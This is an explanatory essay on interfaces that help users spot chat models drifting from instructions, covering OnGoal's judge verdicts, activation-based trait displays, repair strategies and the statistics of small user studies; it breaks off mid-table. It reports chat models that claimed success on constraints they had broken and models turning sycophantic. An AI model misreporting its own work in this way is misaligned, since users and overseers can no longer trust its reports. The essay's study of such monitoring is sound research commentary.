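**A forgotten instruction** appears as a run of ticks followed by a run of "no" signs, while its line continues down the diagram. The instruction about statistics is still on the list, but the drafts stopped following it. The timeline shows when this happened but not why. The model may have cut the statistics to save space, which the writer can check by clicking through to the third turn.

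**An oscillating instruction** alternates between verdicts. Here, the two language demands switch in opposite directions, so whenever the draft satisfies one boss, it fails the other. OnGoal has no alert for conflicting instructions, and this pattern is the closest thing to one. The writer should probably describe the compromise they want instead of asking for more of one style.

**A bad merge** may produce no crosses or "no" signs. Here "make it shorter" has wrongly replaced the request for tram detail, and every later verdict is a tick. The only clue is in the merged row, where the line from "add detail about the trams" leads to an instruction about something else. A user who looks only for red will miss it. OnGoal could make the loss easier to see by continuing to judge a replaced instruction for another turn or two and showing the result in grey.

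The tick for "make it shorter" is also doubtful. The evaluate prompt doesn't include the previous draft, so GPT-4o can't compare the lengths. Requests such as "add more imagery" or "make it friendlier" also can't be judged properly without both drafts.

Sometimes a whole column of verdicts changes at once because the writer has changed the subject. If the writer stops to ask what the weather is like in May, a correct answer would ignore almost every instruction for the article. Some participants in the OnGoal study noted that not every message was relevant to every goal. A timeline should let the user exclude such a turn or leave it unjudged.

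### Telling a pattern from a mistake by the judge

A single odd verdict is weak evidence, because judges make mistakes. Take the hypothetical judge that wrongly flags 10% of compliant replies. If four drafts all follow an instruction, the chance of at least one false flag is

$$1 - 0.9^4 \approx 34\%$$

If the judge's mistakes are independent, the chance of two false flags in a row is about 3%, so two consecutive "ignored" verdicts deserve more attention than one that reverses in the next turn. But if the judge misreads a sentence that stays in every draft, it may well make the same mistake each time.

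Verdicts seem to have changed often in the OnGoal study, where Coscia and colleagues counted switches between confirmed, contradicted and ignored. The 95% confidence intervals for the average number of switches were 5 to 8.4 with the plain chat and 4.4 to 12.2 with OnGoal. With six instructions and four replies, at most 18 switches are possible. They suggest that OnGoal users were trying out different ways of communicating with the model. Some of the switches could also come from an inconsistent judge, and the study's data can't distinguish these explanations.

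After forming an opinion of the system, one participant "relied more on glancing at" the timeline to see whether anything had turned red. Participants rated the timeline and event list as less useful than OnGoal's other features, but they had only six fixed instructions and a few turns to review.

Three verdicts also can't show gradual change. A draft can get slightly chattier each turn and still keep its tick for formal language until the judge changes its verdict. Showing that drift requires a score.

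### Scores from inside the model

*Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) presents an interface that plots such scores. Built at the MIT Media Lab, it tracks six traits of a chatbot: empathy, toxicity, romanticness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), sophistication and roboticness. It doesn't track whether the chatbot follows particular instructions, so if the writer used it for the Lisbon article, it might show the assistant becoming less robotic, but it wouldn't show that the visitor statistics had disappeared.

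The scores come from the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing text. Language models pass each token (a word or part of one) through a series of layers. At each layer, the activations for a token form a long list of numbers, or vector. Karny and colleagues looked for a direction in these vectors that corresponds to each trait. The chatbot ran on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, because reading activations requires direct access to the model. They built a *trait vector* for sycophancy as follows:

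1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote five pairs of system prompts, which are standing instructions that set a chatbot's behaviour. One prompt in each pair asked for sycophancy and the other for honesty. Claude also wrote 40 questions likely to bring out the difference.
2. Llama answered every question under every system prompt, giving 400 replies.
3. A judge model rated how sycophantic each reply was, and the researchers discarded replies that didn't match their prompt.
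4. They averaged the activations over each remaining reply, then over each group of replies.

The trait vector *v* is the difference between the two group averages:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{sycophantic}} - \bar{h}_{\text{honest}}$$

During a chat, the interface takes the activation *a* at the last token of the user's prompt and calculates

$$s = \frac{a \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

This score measures how far *a* extends in the direction of *v*, in multiples of the length of *v*. Real activation vectors contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the average activation is (4, 3) for sycophantic replies and (2, 2) for honest ones, then *v* = (2, 1) and ‖*v*‖² = 5. An activation of (1, 3) scores (2 + 3)/5 = 1, and one of (−1, 1) scores (−2 + 1)/5 = −0.2.

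The activation at the last token of the prompt reflects the conversation up to that point, so the interface can compute a score and update before the reply appears. That score is a forecast of the reply, whereas OnGoal's judge evaluates the finished text.

The size of a score is easier to interpret than its sign. In the example, the average honest reply scores 6/5 = 1.2 and the average sycophantic one scores 11/5 = 2.2. The formula always places the two averages one unit apart, but it doesn't put zero halfway between them. Here even the average honest reply has a positive score, so the interface would label it "sycophantic". Karny and colleagues then rescale positive and negative scores separately so each trait runs from −1 to 1, but zero stays where it was. Their real vectors may not have this problem, but the method as described has no step to prevent it.

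Karny and colleagues tested the scores with 100 new system prompts per trait, each asking for the trait at a level from 1 to 10. The scores tracked the requested levels with an R² of at least 0.90 for every trait (1 would be a perfect straight-line fit). Three people also rated 60 of the system prompts, and their ratings differed from the intended level by about one point on average. Both results are encouraging, but R² doesn't show whether a score of zero is in the right place, and the people rated the system prompts rather than the chatbot's replies.

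### The sunburst, the drift panel and the swing cue

The interface shows the scores in two linked displays. The *sunburst* is a circular chart of the chatbot's current state. Its inner ring groups traits into desirable (green), potentially harmful (red) and neutral (grey). Twelve wedges surround this ring, one for each end of the six scales, such as "sycophantic" and "honest". A longer wedge means a stronger score.

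The *drift panel* below shows the history of one trait. Each turn is a dot placed between the trait's two ends, and a line joins each dot to the next one below it. A steady slide looks like a diagonal line and an oscillation like a zigzag. Clicking a wedge changes the trait in the panel. Clicking an earlier dot brings back the sunburst for that turn and scrolls the chat to the message that came before the change.

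After each turn, the interface also picks out the trait whose score changed most since the previous one. If *s*<sub>k</sub>(*t*) is the score for trait *k* at turn *t*, it chooses the trait with the largest

$$\lvert s_k(t) - s_k(t-1) \rvert$$

A label such as "Behavioral Swing: Empathetic" then appears under the user's message, and the matching parts of the display pulse. This helps the user notice a sudden change when everything on the screen is updating at once.

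The cue is poor at catching gradual drift. Suppose sycophancy rises by 0.1 every turn, while empathy alternately rises and falls by 0.3. The cue shows empathy each time. After four changes, sycophancy has risen by 0.4 and empathy is back where it started, but sycophancy has never appeared in the cue. Karny and colleagues acknowledge that the cue uses only the two most recent turns and suggest describing longer trends. Comparing each score with its value at the start of the chat would be a simple improvement.

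Some trait scores also barely change. In simulated conversations with an ordinary assistant, messages written to increase empathy raised the empathy score by 0.66 on average, while messages written to increase sycophancy raised the sycophancy score by only 0.06. Either the messages did not make the model much more sycophantic, or the score failed to register the change. In the second case, the display would give little warning of sycophancy.

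### The study of 246 people

Karny and colleagues tested the interface with 246 people recruited online. Each person had two ten-minute chats, one with a helpful assistant and one with a role-playing character, in an order that varied between participants. Nobody saw any scores in the first chat. For the second, the researchers randomly assigned people to one of three groups:

- 81 people had no display, only a list of the traits and their definitions;
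- 85 had a static sunburst, calculated from the system prompt;
- 80 had the full interface, which updated after every turn.

Before each chat, participants read the chatbot's system prompt and predicted its traits on scales from −10 to 10. After the chat, they rated the traits again. The researchers divided the ratings by 10 and compared them with the scores, using the root mean squared error (RMSE):

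$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6}(\text{rating}_k - \text{score}_k)^2}$$

The main outcome compared the ratings after the chat with each trait's average score over the whole conversation. A lower value means closer agreement.

In the first chat, this error averaged 0.64 for the assistant and 0.69 for the role-playing character. The results for the second chat were as follows:

| Comparison | Difference in error (Cohen's *d*) | *p* |
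|---|---|---|
| Either display against none | −0.36 | 0.008 |
| Updating display against static display | −0.32 | 0.037 |

These effects are modest. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread among people. If the errors follow a bell curve, a *d* of −0.36 means that a randomly chosen person with a display would have a lower error than a randomly chosen person without one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The displays helped mostly in chats with the role-playing character.

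People without a display became more confident that they could predict the chatbot's behaviour, by 0.41 points on a seven-point scale (p = 0.046). People with a display showed no significant increase. Karny and colleagues conclude that the displays reduced overconfidence. This is plausible, but a significant change in one group and none in the others doesn't establish that the groups differed. The researchers also didn't register their hypotheses in advance, and two of these results have p-values close to the usual 0.05 cut-off.

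### Measuring accuracy against the display's own scores

The study's main weakness is that it measured participants' accuracy against the same scores that the display showed. Participants with the display could therefore do better just by learning those scores, whether or not the scores described the chatbot correctly. If the scores were wrong, a participant who judged the chatbot correctly would have a high error.

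People could also benefit just by learning how the scale works. If a chatbot's six scores were all 0.4 or −0.4, a participant who left every rating at zero would have an error of 0.4, much lower than the average errors from the first chat. The display could teach people that extreme ratings are usually wrong without teaching them anything about a particular chatbot.

Karny and colleagues reply that participants weren't simply seeing the answer, because they had to judge the chatbot across the whole conversation and couldn't read this off a single turn. One of their results supports this. When they compared ratings with the final scores, which would have been the easiest to copy, the updating display had no significant advantage over the static one. But the drift panel shows every earlier score for a trait, so it isn't hard to estimate an average by eye. More importantly, the reply is about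 how people used the scores, not whether the scores were correct.

The case of participant P224 shows why this matters. P224 asked the role-playing chatbot for advice on making friends and on getting work as an audiobook narrator. The replies read as supportive, and P224 gave the chatbot the highest possible rating for empathy. The empathy score was negative in every turn, with an average of −0.38, and the display flagged a sharp fall in the sixth turn. P224 had seen the display but decided to trust the text: "I can read how the AI responded". The study treats this as a serious mistake. Even if P224 had rated the other five traits perfectly, this one disagreement would have produced an error of

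$$\frac{1 - (-0.38)}{\sqrt{6}} \approx 0.56$$

Another participant, P229, expected an empathetic assistant and watched the score "swing as I asked a new question". After nine questions on subjects such as politics and retirement savings, P229 lowered their empathy rating from 0.4 to −0.4, close to the average score of −0.46. The study counts this as a success. But nobody independently rated the replies in either conversation, so we can't tell whether P229 understood the chatbot better than P224 or only agreed more with the display.

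Participant P146's conversation offers some evidence in favour of the scores. P146 had the static sunburst, which showed a mildly empathetic assistant (0.08), but found the replies "incredibly robotic and uncaring" and gave an empathy rating of −0.7. The hidden scores, calculated from the model's activations, had also turned negative, averaging −0.51 over the last nine turns. P146 couldn't see those scores, so they didn't influence the rating. This is only one case, though, and P224's is evidence against them.

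Karny and colleagues would say that a score can be right even when the text gives no sign of it. They chose activations over a judge model because a chatbot may give in to a user's bias without showing it in its reply. That is a good reason to look inside the model, but a claim about hidden behaviour needs evidence from something else the model does. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), for example, measures a trait using activations, a judge's rating of the text, and the model's decisions in simple games, such as how much money it shares. To check an empathy display, people who hadn't seen the scores could rate the replies. For instructions, the text is usually what matters. If the article includes the statistics the writer asked for, the writer has little reason to worry about a conflicting internal score.

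### Whether a trait vector keeps its meaning

Comparing activation scores along a timeline also requires a trait vector to mean the same thing in the tenth turn as in the first. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found cases where this condition fails. They identified a direction in the activations of Google's Gemma 3 27B that separated true answers from false ones. Then they replayed conversations in which a chatbot discusses its own consciousness or claims spiritual powers. The direction still separated true from false answers to general science questions, but it reversed for questions about the conversation's topic, so false answers scored as true. In a scripted argument between two chatbots over whether they were conscious, the direction flipped back and forth as the model played each side.

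Lampinen and colleagues' results are a reason for caution with role-playing chatbots, where the display seemed to help most. A line that moves steadily across the drift panel could mean the chatbot is changing, the vector is losing its original meaning, or both. But the results don't show that Karny and colleagues' scores reverse. Lampinen and colleagues studied truth and ethics rather than empathy or sycophancy, and found little change in a 4-billion-parameter model. Karny and colleagues also checked that messages could move their scores in the intended directions within 12-turn conversations.

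Displays of this kind may also show less drift in ordinary work. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) used activations to measure how far models moved from their usual assistant persona. Drift appeared most often in conversations about therapy and philosophy, while coding conversations were generally stable. In writing conversations, the model sometimes started further from its usual persona and then moved back. The assistant's persona score could also stay steady while it repeatedly failed to follow a writer's instructions.

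### What happened with two other displays

The updating interface was developed from a static one. *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, IUI 2026) describes a study in which 80 people designed a chatbot for emotional support, and some saw a sunburst based on its system prompt. Participants misjudged 11 of 15 traits relative to the scores, and they expected their chatbots to be more honest and less sycophantic than the scores indicated. People with the sunburst revised their prompts no more often than those without it, ended up with similar chatbots and were no more confident in their predictions. They did report more trust in the chatbot (5.60 out of 7, against 5.13) and rated the display as very helpful. So people can like a display, and trust a chatbot more because of it, without changing how they design the chatbot. One participant did describe something close to catching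 a violation. They had asked for truth and honesty, the sunburst showed that the chatbot wasn't prioritizing them, and the chatbot then gave false information.

*Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, September 2026) tested a display of a coding agent's changes. A graph beside the chat showed the main parts of a program and marked the ones the agent had just changed. Sixteen developers completed three tasks that built on one another, eight with the graph and eight with only the chat. The two groups scored similarly on the main test of program understanding (6.0 and 5.5 out of 16). The chat-only group took a median of 4.5 minutes longer on the later tasks than on the first, while the graph group kept a steady pace. The graph group also trusted the agent slightly less, but all eight said they had accepted at least some changes without really checking them. After 19 updates that marked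 changed parts, they inspected an affected part or connection only 9 times before their next request. With so few participants, the differences between the groups are uncertain, but marking the changes did not ensure that developers inspected them.

### Plotting an instruction instead of a trait

A timeline for instructions could borrow the drift panel without using activations. A judge model could score each draft from 0 to 10 on "use formal and technical language", and the interface could plot the results beside the verdicts. Suppose the judge treats anything below 5 as a violation:

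| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formality score | 9 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Verdict | Confirmed | Confirmed | Confirmed | Contradicted |

The scores decline by the third draft, before the verdicts first indicate a problem in the fourth, so the writer could ask the model to restore the earlier tone before the article becomes too chatty for the pragmatic boss.

As with verdicts, the judge should score the same draft several times, and the interface should show the range. If an unchanged draft scores anywhere from 7 to 9, the drop from 9 to 8 isn't evidence of drift. The interface should probably compare each new draft with the last one the writer approved, because the first draft may never have been right. If the writer has asked for a friendlier article, the line should fall, and the interface could mark that request on the timeline so that the change doesn't look like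 drift. OnGoal already records which messages introduced or replaced each instruction, but no study has tested a graded timeline like this.

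## Correcting the model after a failure is noticed

*Repair* is what the user does to bring the model back to the instructions after noticing a violation. A display can show that a draft of the Lisbon article contradicts "prefer facts over figurative language", but the writer still has to send a message asking the model to fix it, and that message may not work. *Feedback Friction* (2025) documents models failing to fully incorporate corrections, and changing the sampling method helped only modestly. The models in that study are old now, but people still tend to send several corrections in a row.

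The user study of OnGoal is the main evidence on whether a display changes how people repair a conversation.

### Twenty people and fifteen minutes

Coscia and colleagues recruited 20 people from a university and a company. Sixteen were students, mostly in computing fields, and the other four were researchers and engineers. All had used chat assistants before, and 13 usually kept their conversations under five messages. Ten people (P1 to P10) used a plain chat and ten (P11 to P20) used OnGoal. Neither group knew about the other interface.

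After 12 minutes of practice, each participant had 15 minutes to produce the five-paragraph article for the two bosses. Some articles were about a weekend trip and others were about hosting an event at home. The chat model had to write all the text, and participants thought aloud as they worked.

The plain chat also listed the six demands beside the conversation, along with any new requests that GPT-4o inferred, but it lacked the verdicts, explanations, highlights and timeline. A difference between the groups therefore can't come from seeing the list, but it could come from any of the other features, because the OnGoal group had them all at once.

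After each reply, participants answered questions about one randomly chosen demand. They judged whether the latest reply satisfied it, which the researchers call *evaluating*, and whether the replies so far had been consistent about it, which they call *reviewing*. They also rated their confidence in each answer. After the task, they could review and change their answers while seeing the interface as it had looked at the time. These questions made everyone check the drafts, so the study shows how a display affects people who are already checking.

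### Repeating the brief or pointing at a sentence

Both groups had trouble getting the model to do what they wanted, and both could correct it only by typing in a text box. OnGoal never suggests what to type, but Coscia and colleagues still saw the two groups correct the model in different ways.

People using the plain chat often began with a long prompt meant to cover every demand. When the model seemed stuck, they sent much the same prompt again. One participant, P2, found the problems "pretty stubborn" and expected to need several turns to move the model away from them. Some kept trying to get every reply to satisfy all six demands perfectly. In later turns, people tended to check a draft only against their first prompt, so they overlooked demands they had left out of it.

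People with OnGoal tried more approaches. For the Lisbon article, the messages might look like this:

| Approach | What the writer might send |
|---|---|
| Repeat the brief | All six demands again, in full |
| Target a passage | "Keep the imagery in the opening, but take it out of the paragraph about transport." |
| Take one conflicting pair at a time | "Let's settle the tone first. Use formal sentences, but address the reader as 'you'." |
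| Revise the demand | "One metaphor is enough. Everything else should be factual." |

P13 asked for imagery in specific passages, the "sections of the article that naturally would have more rich imagery". This is a sensible way to satisfy both bosses, because the same article can have a metaphor in the opening and figures in the transport paragraph. P18 got unstuck by using the explanations to compare "my own mental model to the system's model". Other participants introduced a few demands at a time, such as two that conflicted.

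Some OnGoal users never gave the chat model their demands. They let it write, watched the marks, and asked for changes when something looked wrong. This saves typing but makes users depend heavily on the judge. If the judge wrongly confirms "build credibility through research", the user may never tell the chat model that the pragmatic boss wants research.

These descriptions come from recordings and interviews, and the paper doesn't count how many people used each approach. They fit with other evidence that repeating instructions is a weak way to correct a model. The models that Kruthof tested could restate their constraints while breaking them, so a user who repeats the brief may be telling the model nothing new. Even when those models paused to review the brief, their proposals still grew more complicated than it required. A message that identifies the faulty sentence and explains what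 is wrong with it gives the model new information.

### What people do in ordinary conversations

The OnGoal study had 20 participants and one kind of task. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 249,834 conversations from the Claude website over two weeks in April and May 2026. To protect privacy, Anthropic ran a model over the conversations and gave the researchers only grouped results.

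The model found *friction*, meaning anything that slows the user's progress, in about half of the conversations. Friction includes vague requests, factual errors and misunderstandings, as well as instructions the model didn't follow. In 42% of cases of friction, the user left something out and the model guessed wrong.

Shao and colleagues then grouped the users' responses. In 49.7% of conversations with friction, the user corrected the misunderstanding directly or supplied what was missing. In 22.3%, the user repeated or reworded the request. The first approach ended productively 61.8% of the time, meaning that it led to clarification, refinement or learning. Asking clarifying questions did slightly better, at 67.1%. Some specific moves did better still:

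| What the user did | Productive outcomes |
|---|---|
| Challenged the model's reasoning | 81.5% |
| Asked for a simpler output | 80.3% |
| Corrected a factual error | 76.8% |

Rewording the request without changing what it asked for was less successful and ended unproductively in about a fifth of cases. Coscia and colleagues saw a similar result in the plain-chat group.

The comparison can't show that correcting the model directly instead of rewording the request would help, because people choose a response to suit the problem. A factual error that someone can name is easy to fix, but someone who rewords a request may not know what went wrong. The labels are also rough. The researchers refined the labeling model's instructions until its labels matched their own on samples of only ten conversations. An outcome can also count as productive without a reply that follows the instruction.

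Still, the pattern suggests that a display could help users correct failures as well as notice them. Some users responded to friction with terse commands or vague dissatisfaction and left the model to work out the rest. A writer who can see the sentence that breaks an instruction marked in red has less reason to send a vague message like "that's still not right".

### Starting again or fixing one misunderstanding

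Another option is to try again in a new chat. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) recommends this because persisting with the same conversation was ineffective in its experiments. It also suggests first asking the model to "consolidate everything I've told you so far" and taking the result to the new chat.

An interface like OnGoal already holds such a list, so it could offer a button that opens a new chat with the current instructions and the last good draft. The new chat would omit the withdrawn requests that misled models in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues. But the writer should read the list first, because if an earlier merge replaced the request for tram detail, the new chat will omit that too.

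Restarting also throws away whatever the model had understood correctly. Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, present a method called Loci that tries to remove only the misunderstanding. It treats a conversation as a series of interpretations, each of which rules out some of the things the user might want. When the user rejects a suggestion, at least one interpretation may have ruled out the right answer. Loci gives each interpretation *i* the score

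$$c_i = \sum_{x} b(x)\,[1 - \ell_i(x)]$$

Here *b*(*x*) is the estimated probability that the user wants option *x*, and ℓ<sub>i</sub>(*x*) is 1 if interpretation *i* allows that option and 0 if it rules it out. The score is therefore the estimated probability that interpretation *i* rules out what the user wants.

Suppose an assistant is looking for a hotel in Lisbon and has noted "under €120" and "in Alfama". The user rejects its suggestion. Loci might estimate the following:

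| What the user really wants | Probability |
|---|---|
| A dearer hotel in Alfama | 50% |
| A cheap hotel elsewhere | 25% |
| A dearer hotel elsewhere | 15% |
| Another cheap hotel in Alfama | 10% |

The price limit scores 0.50 + 0.15 = 0.65 and the location scores 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.40. The scores can add up to more than 1 because both notes may be wrong. Loci drops an interpretation with a very high score, asks the user about one with a moderate score, and otherwise continues. Here it would probably ask, "Does the hotel have to be under €120?"

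In automated tests across four domains, Loci needed 46–79% fewer extra turns to recover than the best alternative. Those tests involved finding a target in a fixed set of options, and the method assumes that the user answers its checks reliably. Writing an article doesn't involve a fixed set of options, and a writer may not know whether 310 words would be acceptable. A chat interface could still use a similar check. If several drafts in a row contradict an instruction and the writer's corrections haven't helped, the interface could ask whether the instruction is still right before the writer sends a fourth correction.

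### Less effort, and about the same article

Most of the measured benefits of OnGoal concern how hard the work felt. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals, and the last column is the paper's own label for the strength of the evidence:

| Measure | Plain chat | OnGoal | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 3.9 [3.2, 4.6] | 2.7 [2.4, 3.0] | Strong |
| Effort of reviewing | 3.2 [2.5, 3.9] | 2.0 [1.7, 2.6] | Strong |
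| Effort of reading | 4.0 [3.6, 4.4] | 3.3 [2.6, 3.9] | Weak |
| Seconds spent reading | 66.5 [43.4, 89.6] | 56.8 [42.0, 71.7] | Weak |
| Seconds spent evaluating | 29.8 [20.9, 38.6] | 34.1 [22.9, 45.3] | Weak |
| Seconds spent reviewing | 19.7 [15.0, 24.5] | 24.4 [17.6, 31.2] | Weak |
| Instructions confirmed, of six | 3.8 [3.4, 4.2] | 3.7 [3.3, 4.1] | None |
| Instructions contradicted | 0.9 [0.6, 1.1] | 0.7 [0.5, 0.9] | None |
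| Instructions ignored | 1.3 [1.0, 1.7] | 1.7 [1.3, 2.1] | Weak |

The drop in mental demand is large, and participants' comments are consistent with it. P17 said that OnGoal "reduced the cognitive load for me as a writer" because they no longer had to keep all the demands in mind. P7, who used the plain chat, spent so long reading that they "couldn't pay attention to quality" and didn't notice grammatical errors until the end.

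The measured times don't really support the claim in the paper's abstract that OnGoal users spent less time as well as less effort. Reading, evaluating and reviewing add up to 116.0 seconds with the plain chat and 115.3 seconds with OnGoal. OnGoal users spent about 10 seconds less on reading and 9 seconds more on evaluating and reviewing, so they seem to have shifted time from reading to checking, though none of the three differences is clear by itself. OnGoal users also took longer to go back over their answers after the task, at 56.6 seconds in total compared with 37.0.

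More checking is a good result for a display meant to expose violations. It surprised Coscia and colleagues, who had expected people to leave the checking to the system. But the extra checking did not produce articles that followed more of the instructions, at least according to the judge. If we treat the two groups' intervals as independent, the difference is −0.1 instructions, with a range from about −0.7 to +0.5. A small improvement or a small decline is therefore possible, but an improvement of one whole instruction is unlikely.

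This doesn't prove that the repairs failed. The GPT-4o step that counted the confirmed instructions is the one participants considered the least accurate part of OnGoal, and noise in its judgments can hide a real difference. The paper also doesn't specify whether the counts describe the final articles or an average over all drafts, which would include drafts that people hadn't yet repaired.

The task also limits what the count can show, because the bosses' demands conflict. A change that satisfies one may work against the other, so the total can stay the same while the article becomes a better compromise. OnGoal is particularly bad at recognizing repairs like P13's. If the model moves all the imagery into the opening, as the writer asked, the judge still applies "prefer facts over figurative language" to the whole reply. It may then quote the opening and return *contradicted*.

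### How overlapping intervals can still differ

Coscia and colleagues say they consider a result significant if the two confidence intervals don't overlap. Several results that they label as strong don't meet this rule. For the effort of reviewing, for example, the intervals overlap slightly, since the plain-chat interval starts at 2.5 and the OnGoal interval ends at 2.6. The labels are still mostly reasonable, because the stated rule is stricter than necessary.

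A confidence interval extends a certain distance, the *margin of error*, on either side of the average. Two intervals stay apart only if the difference between the averages is larger than the two margins added together. But chance is unlikely to push one group's average to the top of its range and the other's to the bottom at the same time. The margin for the difference between two separate groups is therefore smaller than the sum:

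$$m_{\text{difference}} \approx \sqrt{m_1^2 + m_2^2}$$

People spent an average of 16.8 seconds [12.0, 21.7] reviewing after the task with the plain chat and 30.0 seconds [21.2, 38.9] with OnGoal, a difference of 13.2 seconds. The two intervals overlap slightly because their margins of error, about 4.85 and 8.85 seconds, add up to 13.7, which is more than the difference. But the margin of error for the difference itself is only about 10.1 seconds, so the difference is significant at the usual 5% level.

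Cumming and Finch, in *Inference by Eye*, turn this into a rule for reading charts. With at least ten people in each group and margins of broadly similar size, two averages differ significantly if the overlap is no more than about half the average margin. OnGoal's groups have exactly ten people each. Applied to some of the results, the rule gives:

| Result | Paper's label | Overlap | Average margin | Overlap as a share of the margin |
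|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds reviewing after the task | Strong | 0.5 | 6.9 | 7% |
| Effort of reviewing | Strong | 0.1 | 0.58 | 17% |
| Confidence in evaluating a reply | Strong | 0.1 | 0.28 | 36% |
| Effort of reading | Weak | 0.3 | 0.53 | 57% |
| Instructions ignored | Weak | 0.4 | 0.38 | 107% |

All three strong results pass, but the two weak ones don't. This check isn't needed for mental demand, because its intervals don't overlap. The paper's summary still lists the effort of reading among its significant differences.

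The intervals that Coscia and colleagues report may be too narrow. They calculated them by *bootstrapping*, which means drawing thousands of new samples from the existing data and seeing how much the average varies. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014) warns that the simplest version of this method gives intervals that are too narrow for small samples. With ten people, they are nearly a fifth narrower than those from the standard formula. If Coscia and colleagues used this version, the results for mental demand and for reviewing time after the task would still hold after correction. The result for the effort of reviewing would be borderline, and the result for confidence would no longer hold.

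The paper also reports about 20 comparisons between the groups. If OnGoal made no difference, we would expect one of them to look significant by chance. Cumming and Finch advise more caution when a study makes many comparisons. But the results for mental demand and reviewing effort support each other, so chance is less likely to explain both, and the claim that OnGoal made the work feel easier is fairly safe.

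### Which views people found useful

After the task, OnGoal users rated how useful each view was, overall and for particular purposes:

| View | Overall | For evaluating the latest reply | For reviewing earlier replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks below each message | 4.0 [3.2, 4.7] | 3.4 [2.5, 4.2] | 2.9 [2.2, 3.6] |
| List of instructions | 3.9 [3.3, 4.4] | 3.7 [3.1, 4.2] | 3.7 [3.0, 4.4] |
| Explanations | | 4.2 [3.6, 4.8] | |
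| Single-instruction view | | | 3.8 [3.1, 4.5] |
| Timeline | 3.0 [2.0, 4.0] | | |
| Event list | 2.0 [1.9, 2.1] | | |

(Blank cells are ratings that the paper's text doesn't give.)

The ratings suggest that people used the features in an order that suits repair. They noticed from the marks that something was wrong, learned what and where from the explanations, and used the single-instruction view to check whether it had been wrong before. P14 would click on an instruction and "immediately see why the goal was being satisfied". The timeline and event list came last, though people who used them expected them to help more with tracking their own changing requests.

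The paper gives the scale as 1 to 7, which would put even the explanations barely above the midpoint. These ratings are middling for an interface that made the work feel much easier, and may mean that people relied on a couple of simple features and had little use for the rest.

Participants also rated the accuracy of OnGoal's three steps from 1 to 5. The infer step got 4.1 [3.6, 4.6], the merge step 4.0 [3.0, 5.0] and the evaluate step 2.9 [2.4, 3.4]. The rule about overlap doesn't apply because the same ten people rated all three steps. Cumming and Finch say to look instead at each person's difference between the scores being compared. The paper doesn't report those differences, but they are hardly needed to compare the infer and evaluate steps, whose scores differ by 1.2. The margin for that difference can't be larger than the two steps' margins combined, which is 1.0.

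The step that people trusted least produces every red, yellow and green mark. The high rating for merging is weaker evidence than it seems, because the six demands were locked and GPT-4o couldn't merge them.

### Agreeing with the judge

OnGoal users agreed with the judge's verdicts more often than people who couldn't see them, perhaps because the display showed users evidence they had missed. P18, for instance, changed a "no" to a "yes" because the explanation pointed to relevant examples in the reply. Such examples are easy to overlook in a long draft, and finding one is a good reason to change an answer.

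The other explanation is that people deferred to the judge, as they do in similar tasks. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 people label quotations from community discussions by theme, a task in which several answers can be reasonable. People who saw a model's suggested labels worked no faster, but they were more confident and often adopted the suggestions. The model then scored higher when it was graded against these people's labels. *Aligning Human and LLM Judgments* (2024), a study of a tool for AI-assisted grading, also describes users who changed their expected results to match the AI's, especially after reading its explanations. Agreement between OnGoal's users and its judge is therefore poor evidence that the judge is accurate.

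A third possibility is that people's standards changed as they worked. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) calls this *criteria drift*. People need criteria to grade a model's outputs, but they need to grade some outputs to find out what their criteria are. A writer may not know how much imagery counts as "rich" until a draft has too much of it. If so, revising a demand after seeing a draft is a normal part of writing.

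It can also be a way of accepting a failure. P12 was pleased that the model had detected the conflict between the demands and produced different versions to suit them, saying "This is clever." But the task was to write a single article for both bosses, and Coscia and colleagues list producing multiple versions among the unexpected behaviours that can derail a conversation. The versions may have given P12 a useful starting point for a compromise, or P12 may have stopped asking for one.

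Some people resisted the judge. P14 sometimes had to "go against the system" and found this took a lot of effort. P15 objected to any verdict on matters of taste, saying that "there is now a right and wrong in terms of goals", and felt forced to defend a preference that needed no defence. People who disagreed with the judge were less confident in their answers, though the interval for that group is so wide (2.4 to 4.6 out of 5) that the drop could be due to chance.

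P18's explanation and deference probably both contributed. P18's explanation is most plausible for demands such as research and evidence, because the writer can see the quoted figure in the text. Deference is harder to rule out when the demand concerns tone, since a quoted sentence can't show that a whole article is formal enough. Mental demand fell for the group as a whole, but the experiences of P14 and P15 show that a person who kept disagreeing with the judge had to deal with an extra argument they couldn't win.

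### Alerts, summaries and disputed verdicts

Coscia and colleagues propose several additions to address these problems. The first is a set of alerts that users can configure, such as a warning when certain instructions conflict or when OnGoal has merged too many. A conflict alert would help most before the writer starts any repair, because the writer could then choose a compromise straight away instead of asking for formality, losing the friendliness, and asking for that back.

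They also suggest a *snapshot* that summarizes what the model has done and what is left, so that users can check whether they got everything. P11 improvised one by asking the chat model at the end of the task to summarize its progress on the demands, then used OnGoal's highlights to find where it had not followed them. Checking the output this way is essential because the chat models in Kruthof's study almost always reported success on the constraints they had broken. A snapshot should come from a judge separate from the chat model and link each item to the text.

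Another proposal would let a user select a phrase in a reply and trace it, or sentences like it, through the rest of the conversation. This would help with targeted repair, because a writer who approved the sentence about visitor statistics could select it and see at once if a later draft dropped it. Coscia and colleagues also want OnGoal to support instructions that apply to only one part of a text, which would let the judge recognize a successful repair like P13's.

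Letting users dispute a verdict is the proposal that responds most directly to P14 and P15. In the study, users could disagree with the judge but couldn't change its decision. Coscia and colleagues suggest letting users edit a verdict or have the judge redo it, and adding thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that would gradually adapt the judge to the user's preferences.

A thumbs-down is probably too vague for this, because a writer can disagree with a verdict for quite different reasons:

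| Why the writer disagrees | Lisbon example | What should change |
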